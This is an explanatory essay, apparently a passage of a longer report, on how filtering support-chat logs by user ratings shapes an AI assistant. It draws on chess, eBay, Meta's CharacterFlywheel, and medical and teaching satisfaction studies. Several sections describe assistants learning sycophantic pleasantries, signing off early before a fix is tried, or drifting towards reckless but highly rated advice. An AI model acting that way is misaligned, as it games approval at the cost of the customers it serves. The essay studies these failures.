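Luck also affects workers' ratings. If 50 equally good workers each have an 80% chance of a thumbs-up in any rated chat, about five of them will have a perfect score after ten ratings, since $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$. A developer who keeps only the top tenth will then train the model on the chats of those five, who were only lucky. One common remedy is to pull small samples towards the average by adding, say, 20 imaginary chats with 16 thumbs-up to every worker's record. A worker with 10 out of 10 then scores 87%, while one with 95 out of 100 scores 92.5%. The correction for difficulty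 makes the problem worse, because it divides each worker's chats into smaller groups. The new worker's 30% on hard cases is based on only ten chats, so it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

How a company assigns its chats therefore matters a great deal. The software company assigned them by availability. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured skill with their own index, which averaged each worker's rankings on speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction over three months. The company that Fouarge and colleagues studied assigned calls at random, which makes rankings fair if there are enough calls. But before it had the AI tool, its trainers judged each worker on three calls, and trainers and workers often complained that those calls were unrepresentative. Alibaba's matching system used workers' past performance as an input, and Ni and colleagues warn that strong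 and weak workers may have faced different kinds of work as a result. Ratings from such a system are an unreliable basis for choosing which workers an assistant should imitate.

A single rank can also hide that someone is excellent at refunds and hopeless at technical faults. In research on robots and other control tasks, *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) describes a model that learns the task and each demonstrator's skill together, without skill labels, and estimates that skill separately for each kind of situation. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) presents a newer method of this type. When all the demonstrators were poor, its skill estimates got worse as the number of demonstrators fell, so a small shop with mediocre staff probably can't expect much from this approach.

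### Copies that outperform their teachers

It might seem that an imitator can never beat the best operator it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that this is true in one simple setting. If $k$ operators face the same cases and contribute equally, a model that reproduces their mixture $\bar{f}$ earns exactly their average score $R$:

$$R(\bar{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

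But developers don't have to use the mixture as it stands. They can lower the temperature, a setting $\tau$ that changes the probabilities to

$$\pi_\tau(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}$$

At a sampling temperature of $\tau = 1$, the model's probabilities are unchanged. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the model almost always picks the most probable option, which amounts to a vote among the operators.

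To see when the vote helps, imagine that 100 workers tell customers how long they have to return a grinder. The correct answer is 30 days, and 40 workers know it. In one shop, the other 60 guess, and their guesses divide evenly among six wrong answers, with ten workers giving each. In another shop, all 60 remember last year's policy and say 14 days. Here is how often the model gives the correct answer:

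| Temperature | Scattered errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The model learns the answer that operators give most often. Errors that operators make independently are spread across different wrong answers, so they disappear in training. But when a shared error is the most common answer, the model repeats it more consistently than the staff did. Support staff share many errors because they attend the same training, read the same outdated guide and paste from the same library of replies.

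Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small models (50 million parameters) to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only players rated below a set limit. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when the temperature was near zero. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where an ordinary player might blunder. Across all positions, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points.

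A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues found that these players' moves were less varied. They suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not play like a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. So the stronger players probably shared their remaining faults. Zhang and colleagues also say their results show that a model can remove its teachers' errors, but give no evidence that it can find solutions its teachers could not.

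Abreu and colleagues got an even larger effect with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature, but stayed close to 20% at a temperature of 1. They concede that real non-experts often share misconceptions, and describe another way to beat every individual, which is for people to write mostly about what they know. For two experts $a$ and $b$, the model can come out ahead only if

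$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(w_a(x) - w_b(x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_x$ is the quality of an expert's answer to question $x$. Put simply, whoever is better on a topic should tend to have written more about it.

Sending hard complaints to the grinder shop's experienced worker makes ratings a less reliable way to rank the workers, but it improves the mixture of everyone's chats, because most of the logged replies to hard complaints then come from the person who handles them best. A shop that already sends cases to the right people may do better to train on everyone's chats than on only those of the highest-rated workers.

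Chess also has the advantage that a given move is always written the same way. In customer service, staff who know the right answer may phrase it in thirty different ways, while those who are wrong may all paste the same sentence from the reply library. At a low temperature the model favours common wording one token at a time, so it can reproduce the pasted error even when most staff know the right answer. This follows from how the model generates text, but none of these experiments tested it.

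The field studies don't show a support tool outperforming the best staff. At the software company, the top workers' results got slightly worse with the tool, which suggests that its advice was no better than their own. This evidence is indirect because the workers chose which suggestions to use and the tool never handled a chat alone. The tool also dates from 2020 and 2021, and a current model would have far more knowledge of its own.

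### Fewer new examples from the best staff

Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that a successful tool may reduce the supply of good training data. Workers with more than a year's experience at first followed 30% of the tool's suggestions, compared with 37% for newcomers, but within five months the two rates had converged. Highly skilled workers increased their use as quickly as everyone else, even though the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Each time they accept a suggestion, the log records something the model could already write instead of what they would have written themselves.

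The loss matters most when something changes, such as a tax rule. The strongest workers are likely to be the first to find a clear way to explain the new rule to customers. If they instead send the tool's old explanation because it is good enough, the next version of the tool has no better one to learn from. The copied text may even enter the training data labeled "top performer".

Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for signs of decline and found none. Workers who joined later, and so began with a more recently updated version, gained about as much in their first month as earlier ones. This is only mildly reassuring, because just 1,636 of the 5,172 workers used the tool during the study, so most of the staff were still writing their own replies. Zhang and Narayandas's experiment provides no evidence on this, because the supplier never updated the model while it ran, according to the appendix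 to *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*.

At Alibaba, the top fifth of workers used the assistant in 18% of chats and the bottom fifth in 39%, which should preserve more of the top workers' own writing. But over the four weeks, staff sent more and more suggestions unchanged, while they edited suggestions at about the same rate. Edits are probably more useful as training data, since they show where a person thought the model was wrong. Alibaba's system recorded whether staff had edited each suggestion, and a developer who does the same can leave unedited suggestions out of the next training set or give them less weight.

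That keeps copies out of the data but doesn't produce anything new. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest paying workers for the examples they contribute, because a worker whose chats train the tool helps many more customers than they talk to. A manager told the researchers that some support centres already have their most skilled workers review the AI's suggestions and write better alternatives.

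## What a rating records and what it misses

A thumbs-up is recorded only when a user decides to click. That user is reacting at a particular moment to some part of the conversation, with limited knowledge of whether the reply was good. Correcting a ranking for luck and difficulty doesn't address these limits, because it still assumes that each thumbs-up is a fair judgment of the chat.

### Who gives a rating

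Suppose the grinder shop's assistant handles 1,000 chats, and 800 of them satisfy the customer. Satisfied customers leave a rating 10% of the time, and dissatisfied customers 2% of the time, perhaps because most of the dissatisfied ones have already closed the window. The shop receives 80 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down, so about 95% of its ratings are positive, although only 80% of the chats satisfied the customer.

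If a share $s$ of chats satisfy the customer, and satisfied and dissatisfied customers leave ratings with probabilities $r_+$ and $r_-$, then

$$\text{positive share of ratings} = \frac{s\,r_+}{s\,r_+ + (1-s)\,r_-}$$

Suppose a shop has 800 satisfied customers and 200 dissatisfied ones, and 10% of the satisfied customers leave a rating but only 2% of the dissatisfied ones do. About 95% of the ratings will be positive, although only 80% of customers are satisfied. A pop-up that doubled both response rates would give the shop more ratings, but the positive share would still be 95%. If the response rates were swapped, only 44% of ratings would be positive. Non-response can also make a decline in satisfaction look smaller. With the original response rates, if the number of satisfied customers fell from 800 to 600 out of 1,000, the positive share would fall only from 95% to 88%.

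The shop can't work out the true figure from its ratings alone, because it has only two counts (80 and 4) and three unknowns. It would get the same counts if 950 customers were satisfied and about 8% of both satisfied and dissatisfied customers left a rating.

Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, had more data to work from, because buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other. They studied 51,062 auctions of rare coins from 2002. Buyers commented on 68% of them, and 99% of those comments were positive. They counted how often each combination of praise, complaint and silence occurred, and who commented first, then used the counts to estimate how likely traders were to report good and bad experiences. With their most detailed model, they estimated that 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% were very dissatisfied. That implies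 about 10,800 dissatisfied buyers, yet buyers left only 354 neutral or negative comments.

The exact numbers depend on the model, and some eBay buyers stayed silent because a seller they complained about might rate them badly in return. Customers have little reason to fear that from a chatbot. The shop also can't use the method, because only the customer rates a support chat.

Missing ratings do less direct damage to a rating filter than to the shop's satisfaction figures. The 80 chats that the filter keeps did satisfy their customers, although they over-represent people who tend to click. The damage is greater if the developer labels every chat without a thumbs-up as bad, much as Meta did when it trained a model to predict rare heart reactions. For the shop, that would produce 920 "bad" examples, 720 of them from satisfied customers.

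### When users click

Meta ran into several more problems while developing its social chatbots with a process called CharacterFlywheel. The team released a chatbot, collected conversations, trained models to score replies, and used the scores to train the next chatbot, repeating this through 15 versions. The main scores came from a model trained on paid annotators' judgments. But Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict what users would do after a reply, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the chat within ten minutes. They concluded that four biases made these predictions unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. They don't report the size of any of these biases.

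One bias is that users often give a thumbs-up to the final, concrete answer but not to an earlier clarifying question. The thumbs-up model therefore favoured long replies over clarifying questions. Suppose a customer writes only that the grinder "doesn't work". An assistant that guesses the fault immediately is right 40% of the time, while one that first asks what happens when the customer presses the switch is right 80% of the time. If customers give a thumbs-up to 10% of correct answers and to nothing else, the guess gets a thumbs-up 4% of the time and the question never does. An assistant trained to maximise the score of its next reply will guess, even though asking would lead to a thumbs-up 8% of the time.

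Applying the chat's final rating to every reply in it would fix this example, since the question would score 8% and the guess 4%. But it would also give credit to everything else the assistant wrote, including a wrong price that it corrected two messages later. These errors in credit should mostly average out over many chats if wrong prices tend to lower ratings, though they may not in a small log.

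A compromise is to give a reply less credit the further it is from the rating. If the chat's rating is $R$, a reply $k$ replies before the last one receives

$$R_k = \gamma^k R$$

for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the clarifying question scores 7.2% and still beats the guess, but with $\gamma = 0.5$ it scores 4% and only ties. No single value suits every chat, because the reply that solved the problem may have come at any point.

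Nie and colleagues also found that users typically click at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. A model that predicts clicks can therefore learn to score pleasantries highly. They connect this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. A support assistant trained on such scores might also learn to sign off early, writing "Glad I could help!" before the customer has tried the fix. If the developer attaches the click only to the last message, training rewards the goodbye and not the earlier messages that solved the problem.

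### Differences between tasks and moods

The ratio of positive to negative labels in Meta's data also varied widely between types of task, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore learn to base its scores on the type of task instead of the reply.

Suppose the grinder shop has 1,000 rated chats about deliveries, 95% of them with a thumbs-up, and 1,000 about warranty claims, 60% with a thumbs-up. A model that scores every delivery chat high and every warranty chat low has learned nothing about good replies. But if the shop tests it on random pairs of one liked and one disliked chat, it will pick the liked one 75% of the time, guessing when both are on the same topic.

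How much harm this does depends on how the developer uses the scores. Write the score as

$$r(x, y) = b(x) + q(x, y)$$

where $b(x)$ depends only on the conversation so far and $q(x, y)$ on the quality of the reply. If training compares several replies to the same message, $b(x)$ is the same for all of them and cancels out. A rating filter compares replies from different conversations, so nothing cancels. It would keep 950 delivery chats and 600 warranty chats, although the shop started with equal numbers. Even the comparison of replies to one message can fail if a reply can change the task. Some of Meta's chatbots could decide to generate an image without being asked, and a reward model that scored image tasks highly might have encouraged them to do so too often.

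Nie and colleagues also found that the reward models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in previous turns and too little to the latest reply. A careless reply to a happy user can therefore score higher than a skilful reply to an angry one. If the developer selects training examples with these scores, the training set will contain many replies to satisfied users and few examples of how to rescue a conversation that is going badly.

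Nie and colleagues did keep two of the predictions, whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the chat, as extra scores for ranking candidate replies when choosing examples to imitate. The candidates for each example answered the same message, so the effects of task and mood should have mostly cancelled out, but preferences for long answers and pleasantries would still have affected the ranking.

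### What users can't judge

Even if every user rated every reply promptly and in a neutral mood, the ratings would miss some faults. People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they often can't recognise a wrong one. Suppose 10 of 100 replies are wrong and users notice three of them. Removing those three from the training data lowers the error rate only from 10% to about 7%, and the errors that remain are the plausible ones. A programmer who asks a coding agent for a login page can see that the page opens, but may not notice that it stores passwords unencrypted.

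Other faults, such as a promised lid that never ships, appear only after the user has rated the conversation. On eBay, where traders had about 90 days to comment, Dellarocas and Wood found that complaints arrived later than praise, probably because traders first tried to resolve the problem. A shop that asks for a rating as the chat window closes will miss these later complaints. Ratings can also improve when later outcomes don't. Alibaba's assistant raised ratings but did not change how often customers came back within three days with the same problem.

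A response may also harm someone who can't rate it. An assistant could help a customer blame the courier for a grinder that the customer dropped, and the customer might rate the help highly. Similarly, a programmer may approve a coding agent's quick fix that a colleague later has to maintain.

Sometimes the correct reply is a refusal. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) reviews research showing that patients often request tests or treatments with little or no medical benefit, that doctors frequently agree, and that patients tend to be more satisfied when they do. Doctors whose pay depends more on satisfaction are also more likely to order advanced scans for acute low back pain. But the paper also cites studies in which patients who didn't get what they asked for stayed satisfied because the doctor addressed the worry behind the request, although such conversations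 take longer. Similarly, an assistant that has to tell a customer the warranty has expired could offer a cheap replacement lid. A thumbs-up doesn't distinguish that reply from one that gives the customer a free lid the shop doesn't owe.

### Students' ratings of professors

Researchers can sometimes measure the outcome of a human service separately from people's satisfaction with it, which lets them test whether satisfaction tracks quality. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) used records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random in compulsory courses. All Calculus I classes had the same syllabus and exams. Each professor marked one exam question for all students, so nobody could raise their own class's grades by marking leniently. Students then had to take mathematics, science and engineering courses that built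 on calculus, so Carrell and West could estimate each calculus professor's effect on grades both in calculus and in the later courses.

Students' ratings of professors had a rank correlation of +0.36 with the professors' effect on calculus grades and −0.31 with their effect on later grades. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in the ratings. Even on the question about how much students had learned, professors who scored higher tended to have students who did better in calculus and worse afterwards. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may have taught more narrowly to the exam, which all professors saw in advance, while experienced ones gave students a deeper understanding.

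However, the effects are small. Having a calculus professor one standard deviation better at preparing students for later courses raised later grades by only about 5% of a standard deviation. Carrell and West also mention that students with disappointing calculus grades may have worked harder afterwards, in which case their later success wouldn't show that their professor taught well. The negative relationship comes from calculus, and an earlier version of their paper reports that across all subjects, ratings were merely "poor predictors" of later achievement. The safest conclusion is probably that students could judge how well a professor prepared them for the current exam but not how useful the teaching would be later.

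### Patients' ratings of doctors and hospitals

Fenton and colleagues' own findings are more alarming but less certain. They used a national survey in which 51,946 American adults rated their care from 0 to 10 and reported how often doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. In the following year, the most satisfied quarter cost 8.8% more to treat than the least satisfied quarter and had 12% higher odds of a hospital stay. Fenton and colleagues also checked death records for 36,428 of the participants over an average of 3.9 years. The most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of death (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%), after adjustment for age, income, health and other factors.

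One explanation is that doctors pleased patients with unnecessary treatment, which sometimes harmed them. Another is that very ill people rely more on their doctors and appreciate them more. Fenton and colleagues tested the second explanation by excluding patients who had both poor self-rated health and at least three chronic diseases, and the difference in risk grew to 44%. However, a reanalysis of the same survey, *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, found the association only for deaths that medical care could not have prevented, which is strange if bad care was the cause. More than half of the respondents also moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale within a year, so a single survey is a poor measure of the care someone received over several years.

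Several of Fenton's original team studied the question again with 92,952 people. In *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019) found no association between satisfaction and mortality when they adjusted only for social and demographic factors. When they also adjusted for self-reported health, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying during the two-year survey, but the association held only for women.

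The adjustment might have created the association. Some people may rate both their own health and their doctors generously. If a generous rater and a harsh one both describe their health as "good", the generous one is probably sicker. Comparing people with the same self-rated health would therefore link higher satisfaction to death even if the doctors' behaviour made no difference. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why the association appeared only after the adjustment.

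However, stronger evidence links higher patient satisfaction to better outcomes, at least in hospitals. In *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality*, Doyle, Graves and Gruber studied American emergency patients who arrived by ambulance. Ambulance companies tend to favour particular hospitals, and which company answers a call is largely a matter of chance, so similar patients end up in different hospitals. Patients taken to hospitals with lower satisfaction scores were more likely to be readmitted or die. According to MIT Sloan, though, the strongest predictor was the hospital's death rate over the previous three years. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, a 2014 research review by Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, also linked better patient experiences to better clinical outcomes and greater safety in hospitals.

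### Detecting failures

Hospital scores average the answers of many patients, contacted between two days and six weeks after discharge, and are adjusted for age, health and other characteristics. A thumbs-up in a chatbot log, by contrast, is usually one volunteer's reaction to one conversation. Averaging removes much of the effect of luck and individual mood, so hospital ratings can identify a poor hospital even if they are unreliable about any single patient's care.

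The same seems to be true online. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) modelled how buyers learn about eBay sellers from biased ratings, and found that buyers would classify a seller correctly more than 95% of the time after 25 transactions. In a small study at Meta, Nie and colleagues found that ranking versions of the chatbot by predicted thumbs-up gave much the same order as ranking them by the annotator-based reward model. That is some evidence that ratings can be used to compare whole assistants, although both measures concerned engaging conversation, not correct answers.

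Individual bad ratings can also be informative. In Dellarocas and Wood's eBay data, buyers reported that the item never arrived in 40% of their negative comments and complained about its quality in another 35%. Very dissatisfied traders were also more likely to comment than mildly dissatisfied ones.

Suppose that five of the grinder shop's 1,000 chats get a thumbs-down, including one that a satisfied customer clicked by mistake. Dissatisfied customers still account for 80% of those five chats, compared with 20% of all chats, so the five are worth reading. But the other 196 dissatisfied customers are among the 916 who left no rating. They make up 21% of that group, almost the same as their share of all chats, so the shop learns almost nothing from the absence of a complaint.

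## What selecting by rating does to the data, once and repeatedly

Filtering by rating changes how common each kind of reply is in the training data, but not the wording of the replies. If the model copies the remaining examples accurately, the filter's effect is easy to calculate, and the calculation shows that ratings can rise while the assistant solves fewer problems.

### One round of filtering

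Take one customer message $x$ and all the replies that operators have given to it. Reply $y$ makes up a share $\pi(y \mid x)$ of them and has a probability $a(x,y)$ of getting a thumbs-up. If the filter keeps only replies with a thumbs-up, the new share is

$$\pi'(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\,\frac{a(x,y)}{\bar a(x)}, \qquad \bar a(x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,a(x,y)$$

This is Bayes' rule, and the new share is the probability that the operator wrote $y$, given that the customer clicked thumbs-up. A reply that earns a thumbs-up twice as often as average becomes twice as common. Leaving a reply unrated lowers its share as much as giving it a thumbs-down.

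In this invented example, a customer's grinder has stopped working. Some staff send the right fix in one curt line, some write warmly but suggest the wrong fix, and some write warmly and suggest the right one.

| Kind of reply | Share of log | Gets a thumbs-up | Solves the problem | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but curt | 50% | 30% | 90% | 32% |
| Warm but wrong | 30% | 60% | 20% | 38% |
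| Warm and right | 20% | 70% | 95% | 30% |

The filter keeps 47% of the replies. A model that reproduces the proportions in the filtered data gets a thumbs-up 53% of the time, up from 47%, but solves 65% of problems, down from 70%.

### Why ratings can rise while quality falls

Write $q(x,y)$ for the probability that a reply solves the problem, as a simple measure of service quality. Its average is $\bar q$ before filtering and $E[aq]/\bar a$ afterwards, where $E$ means the average over the original replies. The change is therefore

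$$\Delta \bar q = \frac{E[aq]}{\bar a} - \bar q = \frac{E[aq] - \bar a\,\bar q}{\bar a} = \frac{\text{Cov}(a,q)}{\bar a}$$

The covariance is positive if the replies that customers like are more likely to work than the others, and negative if they are less likely to. In the example it is $0.304 - 0.47 \times 0.70 = -0.025$. Dividing by 0.47 gives a fall of about 0.053, which is the drop from 70% to 65%. Evolutionary biologists use the same formula to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait.

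The formula works for any property of a reply, including its chance of a thumbs-up. Putting $a$ in place of $q$ gives

$$\Delta \bar a = \frac{\text{Var}(a)}{\bar a}$$

Variance is never negative, so filtering raises the thumbs-up rate unless customers like all the replies equally. If a shop's ratings improve after retraining, the shop can tell that the filter selected for replies customers like, but not whether the assistant solves more problems.

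The sign of the covariance depends on the service. It is probably positive where many bad replies are obviously bad, such as rude messages or answers to a different question. In the grinder example, it is negative because half the replies in the log are accurate but customers find them cold.

A developer checking the sign should do so separately for each kind of question. Suppose half of all chats are about the broken grinder and the other half are delivery questions, where every reply has a 95% chance of solving the problem and a 90% chance of getting a thumbs-up. Across the whole log, 82.5% of replies solve the problem. Among the replies that the filter keeps, 84.6% do, so the training set looks better. But the retrained assistant solves only 79.8% of problems when it gets the original mix of questions. The training set improved because the filter kept more of the easy delivery chats, while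 the replies about broken grinders got worse.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, prove a related result for a model that trains on outputs chosen by a mix of genuine and malicious users, the latter perhaps hired by a competitor. The genuine users' average reward is guaranteed to rise if the malicious users' scores are positively correlated with theirs. If the correlation is negative, the guarantee no longer holds, and the average may fall or oscillate.

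### Continuing for several rounds

The shop can put the retrained assistant to work, collect new ratings and filter again. If customers' tastes stay the same and each model copies its training set accurately, the shares after $n$ rounds are

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,a(x,y)^n$$

This is the same as keeping a reply from the original log only if $n$ customers in a row would have given it a thumbs-up. The table continues the grinder example, with and without the replies that are both warm and right.

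| Rounds | Thumbs-up, all three kinds | Solved, all three kinds | Thumbs-up, no warm and right replies | Solved, no warm and right replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 70% | 41% | 64% |
| 1 | 53% | 65% | 46% | 52% |
| 2 | 59% | 62% | 51% | 41% |
| 3 | 62% | 61% | 55% | 32% |
| 5 | 65% | 65% | 59% | 23% |
| 8 | 67% | 72% | 60% | 20% |
| 20 | 69% | 90% | 60% | 20% |

With all three kinds of reply, the filter first removes the curt ones, and quality falls because most of them were correct. By the fifth round, curt replies make up only 2% of the total. The remaining replies are warm, and customers slightly prefer the ones that work. Quality then recovers, but it takes eight rounds to pass its starting level.

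If staff never wrote a reply that was both warm and correct, the share of problems solved drops from 64% to 20% and doesn't recover, even though the thumbs-up rate still rises in every round. Repeated filtering shifts the data towards whichever reply in the log has the best ratings, but it can't add a better one.

The example treats the kinds of reply as fixed, but a capable language model might add a new kind by learning a warm tone from one set of replies and the right fix from another, then combining them. How often this happens has to be measured, because it can't be calculated from the formula.

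### Gambles whose failures disappear

With star ratings, a developer also has to choose a cut-off, and a very strict one can favour reckless replies. Suppose that when a customer's grinder jams, half the staff offer a repair, which earns four stars 90% of the time and five stars 10% of the time. The other half tell the customer to free the blades with a screwdriver. This works 40% of the time and earns five stars, but otherwise it breaks the grinder and earns one.

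Repair chats average 4.1 stars and screwdriver chats 2.6. But a filter that keeps only five-star chats keeps 40% of the screwdriver chats and 10% of the repair chats, so four fifths of the chats in the new training set recommend the screwdriver. Training on this set lowers the model's average rating from 3.35 stars to 2.9. Keeping chats with four stars or more would have raised it to 3.67.

The five-star training set is also misleading about what happens next. In every screwdriver chat it contains, the customer writes back to say that the grinder works. The filter removes the chats about broken grinders, so collecting more logs doesn't add any to the set.

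Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrate the problem with a small gambling game. A player chooses at random among three actions. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Among the rounds that paid exactly 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used this gamble. A model that imitates those rounds earns

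$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

on average, although the safe action would have earned 1 every time. The same flaw affects methods that keep all the data and label it with the outcome. Asking such a model for a five-star reply amounts to asking which replies preceded five stars in the log, and lucky gambles are among them.

Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained this way can reliably achieve an outcome only if selecting for that outcome doesn't change how the world appears to respond. For a support chat, write $o$ for what the customer reports after reply $y$. The condition is then roughly

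$$P(o \mid x, y, \text{kept}) = P(o \mid x, y)$$

The screwdriver advice violates it, since the advice works 100% of the time in the kept chats but 40% in reality. To fix this, Paster and colleagues group similar courses of action, including those that failed, and give every example in a group the group's average score. All the screwdriver chats would then count as 2.6 stars, even the ones that ended well.

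Paster and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random. A model trained to aim for a win won about 60% of the time, and increasing its training data from 5% to 100% of a 5-million-frame log made no difference. A model trained with averaged scores won about 80% of the time. They list conversation among the tasks where luck matters, but they didn't test it. Their grouping method also needs a reasonably good model of how the world responds, which for a support tool means predicting how customers will respond.

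Luck affects ratings less when people judge a reply by its text. OpenAI's labellers scored samples for text-davinci-002 without seeing whether any advice in them worked, so keeping only samples rated 7 out of 7 was less likely to favour risky advice that happened to succeed. A customer who rates a chat after trying the advice gives better information about whether it worked, but that rating also depends more on luck.

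### A cap on what one filter can do

The filter formula contains a useful guarantee. A probability can't exceed 1, so if the filter keeps a fraction $f$ of the replies, then

$$\frac{\pi'(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \frac{a(x,y)}{f} \le \frac{1}{f}$$

A filter that keeps a fraction $f$ of replies can make any reply or behaviour at most $1/f$ times as common. It can raise the average harm per reply by at most the same factor, provided harm is never negative. Suppose one reply in 10,000 tells the customer to open the grinder while it is plugged in. A filter that keeps 47% of replies can raise that to at most about two in 10,000, however highly customers rate the advice. A filter that keeps only the top 1% could raise it to one in 100.

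Jessica Taylor built a proposal for safer AI on this guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, introduces her "quantilizers" as an alternative to systems that maximise a score. A maximiser told to make money on the stock market might crash the market if its score doesn't penalise crashes. *When to use quantilization* defines a quantilizer as a system that ranks the actions in a base distribution by their expected score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. If $q$ is 10%, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution, and if $q$ is 1%, at most a hundred times. A rating filter gives the same protection, with the operators' replies as the base distribution. Reinforcement learning has no cap of this kind, and how far it can move the model depends on the penalty $\beta$.

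The guarantee depends on how well the operators already answer, so the cap protects well against rare disasters but poorly against common errors. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that people may forget to penalise some failures, but should not overlook the mistakes they often make themselves. User ratings do overlook such mistakes when operators often give wrong answers that customers can't recognise. The warm but wrong replies began at 30% of the log, and a cap of about 2.1 times would allow them to reach 64%.

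Repeating the filter weakens the guarantee further, because the caps multiply from round to round. In the grinder example, each of the first eight filters keeps between 47% and 67% of replies. Together they are equivalent to a single filter that keeps 1.7% of the original log, with a cap of about 60 times.

The cap also assumes that the model reproduces the shares in its training data. Before filtering, correct but curt replies are the most common kind, so a model set to always pick the most common kind would solve 90% of broken-grinder problems. After one round, warm but wrong replies are the most common, and a model with the same setting would solve 20%. Real models pick tokens, not kinds of reply, so the change would rarely be this sharp, but a low temperature can turn a modest change in the data into a large change in behaviour.

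### Models trained on their own selected outputs

Most of the research on repeated selection concerns models that produce several outputs and let users choose. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each request, and a public dataset collects the ones that users picked to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed what happens when each new model trains only on choices of this kind from the previous model's outputs. In their model, a user who sees $K$ outputs picks output $k$ with probability

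$$\frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(y_j)}}$$

where $r$ is a score for how much users like it. When $K$ is large, the new share of an output is its old share times $e^{r(y)}$, divided by the average of $e^{r}$. That is the filter formula with $e^{r}$ in place of the chance of a thumbs-up. For smaller $K$, no output can become more than $K$ times as common in one round, which is the $1/f$ cap for keeping one output in $K$.

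Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises in each round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest possible score. As in the rating filter, the gain comes from variety in how much users like the outputs, and selection uses that variety up. In the long run only the outputs with the highest score remain, in the proportions they had relative to one another at the start. They also show that with large $K$, $t$ rounds of selection and imitation produce the same model as reinforcement learning with a penalty of $\beta = 1/t$. A company that repeatedly retrains on the outputs its users pick is therefore slowly optimising for user approval, even if it never builds a reward model.

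The proof assumes that users' scores never change and have a maximum, that the first model already produces some top-scoring outputs, and that each new model matches its training data perfectly. Real models meet none of these conditions exactly. Ferbach and colleagues showed the main effect in practice, though only with small images. They used a model that generates pictures in ten classes, such as planes, cats and ships, and kept 2,500 of its 50,000 outputs in each round. When the score was a classifier's estimate of how likely the picture was to show a plane, the outputs collapsed to planes within ten rounds. In another test, the score was the classifier's confidence in whatever class it chose. This score did not target a particular class, but the mix of classes still became increasingly uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

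### What the loss of variety costs

Losing variety matters when customers send the same message but need different replies, though a support tool doesn't need ten ways of giving the same correct answer. In a hypothetical example, 60% of the people who report a silent grinder have a blown fuse, 40% have a jammed motor, and each group gives a thumbs-up only to advice about its own problem. The log starts with equal amounts of both kinds of advice. After five rounds of filtering, 88% of replies are about the fuse, and after ten rounds 98% are. By then the thumbs-up rate has risen from 50% to 60%, but customers with a jammed motor get the right advice only about one time in 50.

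*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) shows that selection can preserve variety if each group of users makes a fixed share of the choices. Each group picks the outputs it likes best, so its favourites keep entering the training set. If two groups make shares $q$ and $1-q$ of the choices and want clearly different things, the model's outputs settle close to the same split. In the grinder case, that would mean about 60% fuse advice and 40% motor advice.

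But varying the advice helps fewer customers when the model can't tell the groups apart. With that split, a customer gets the right advice $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, compared with 60% if the model mentions the fuse to everyone. Asking whether the motor hums would serve both groups better, if the log contains an example of that question.

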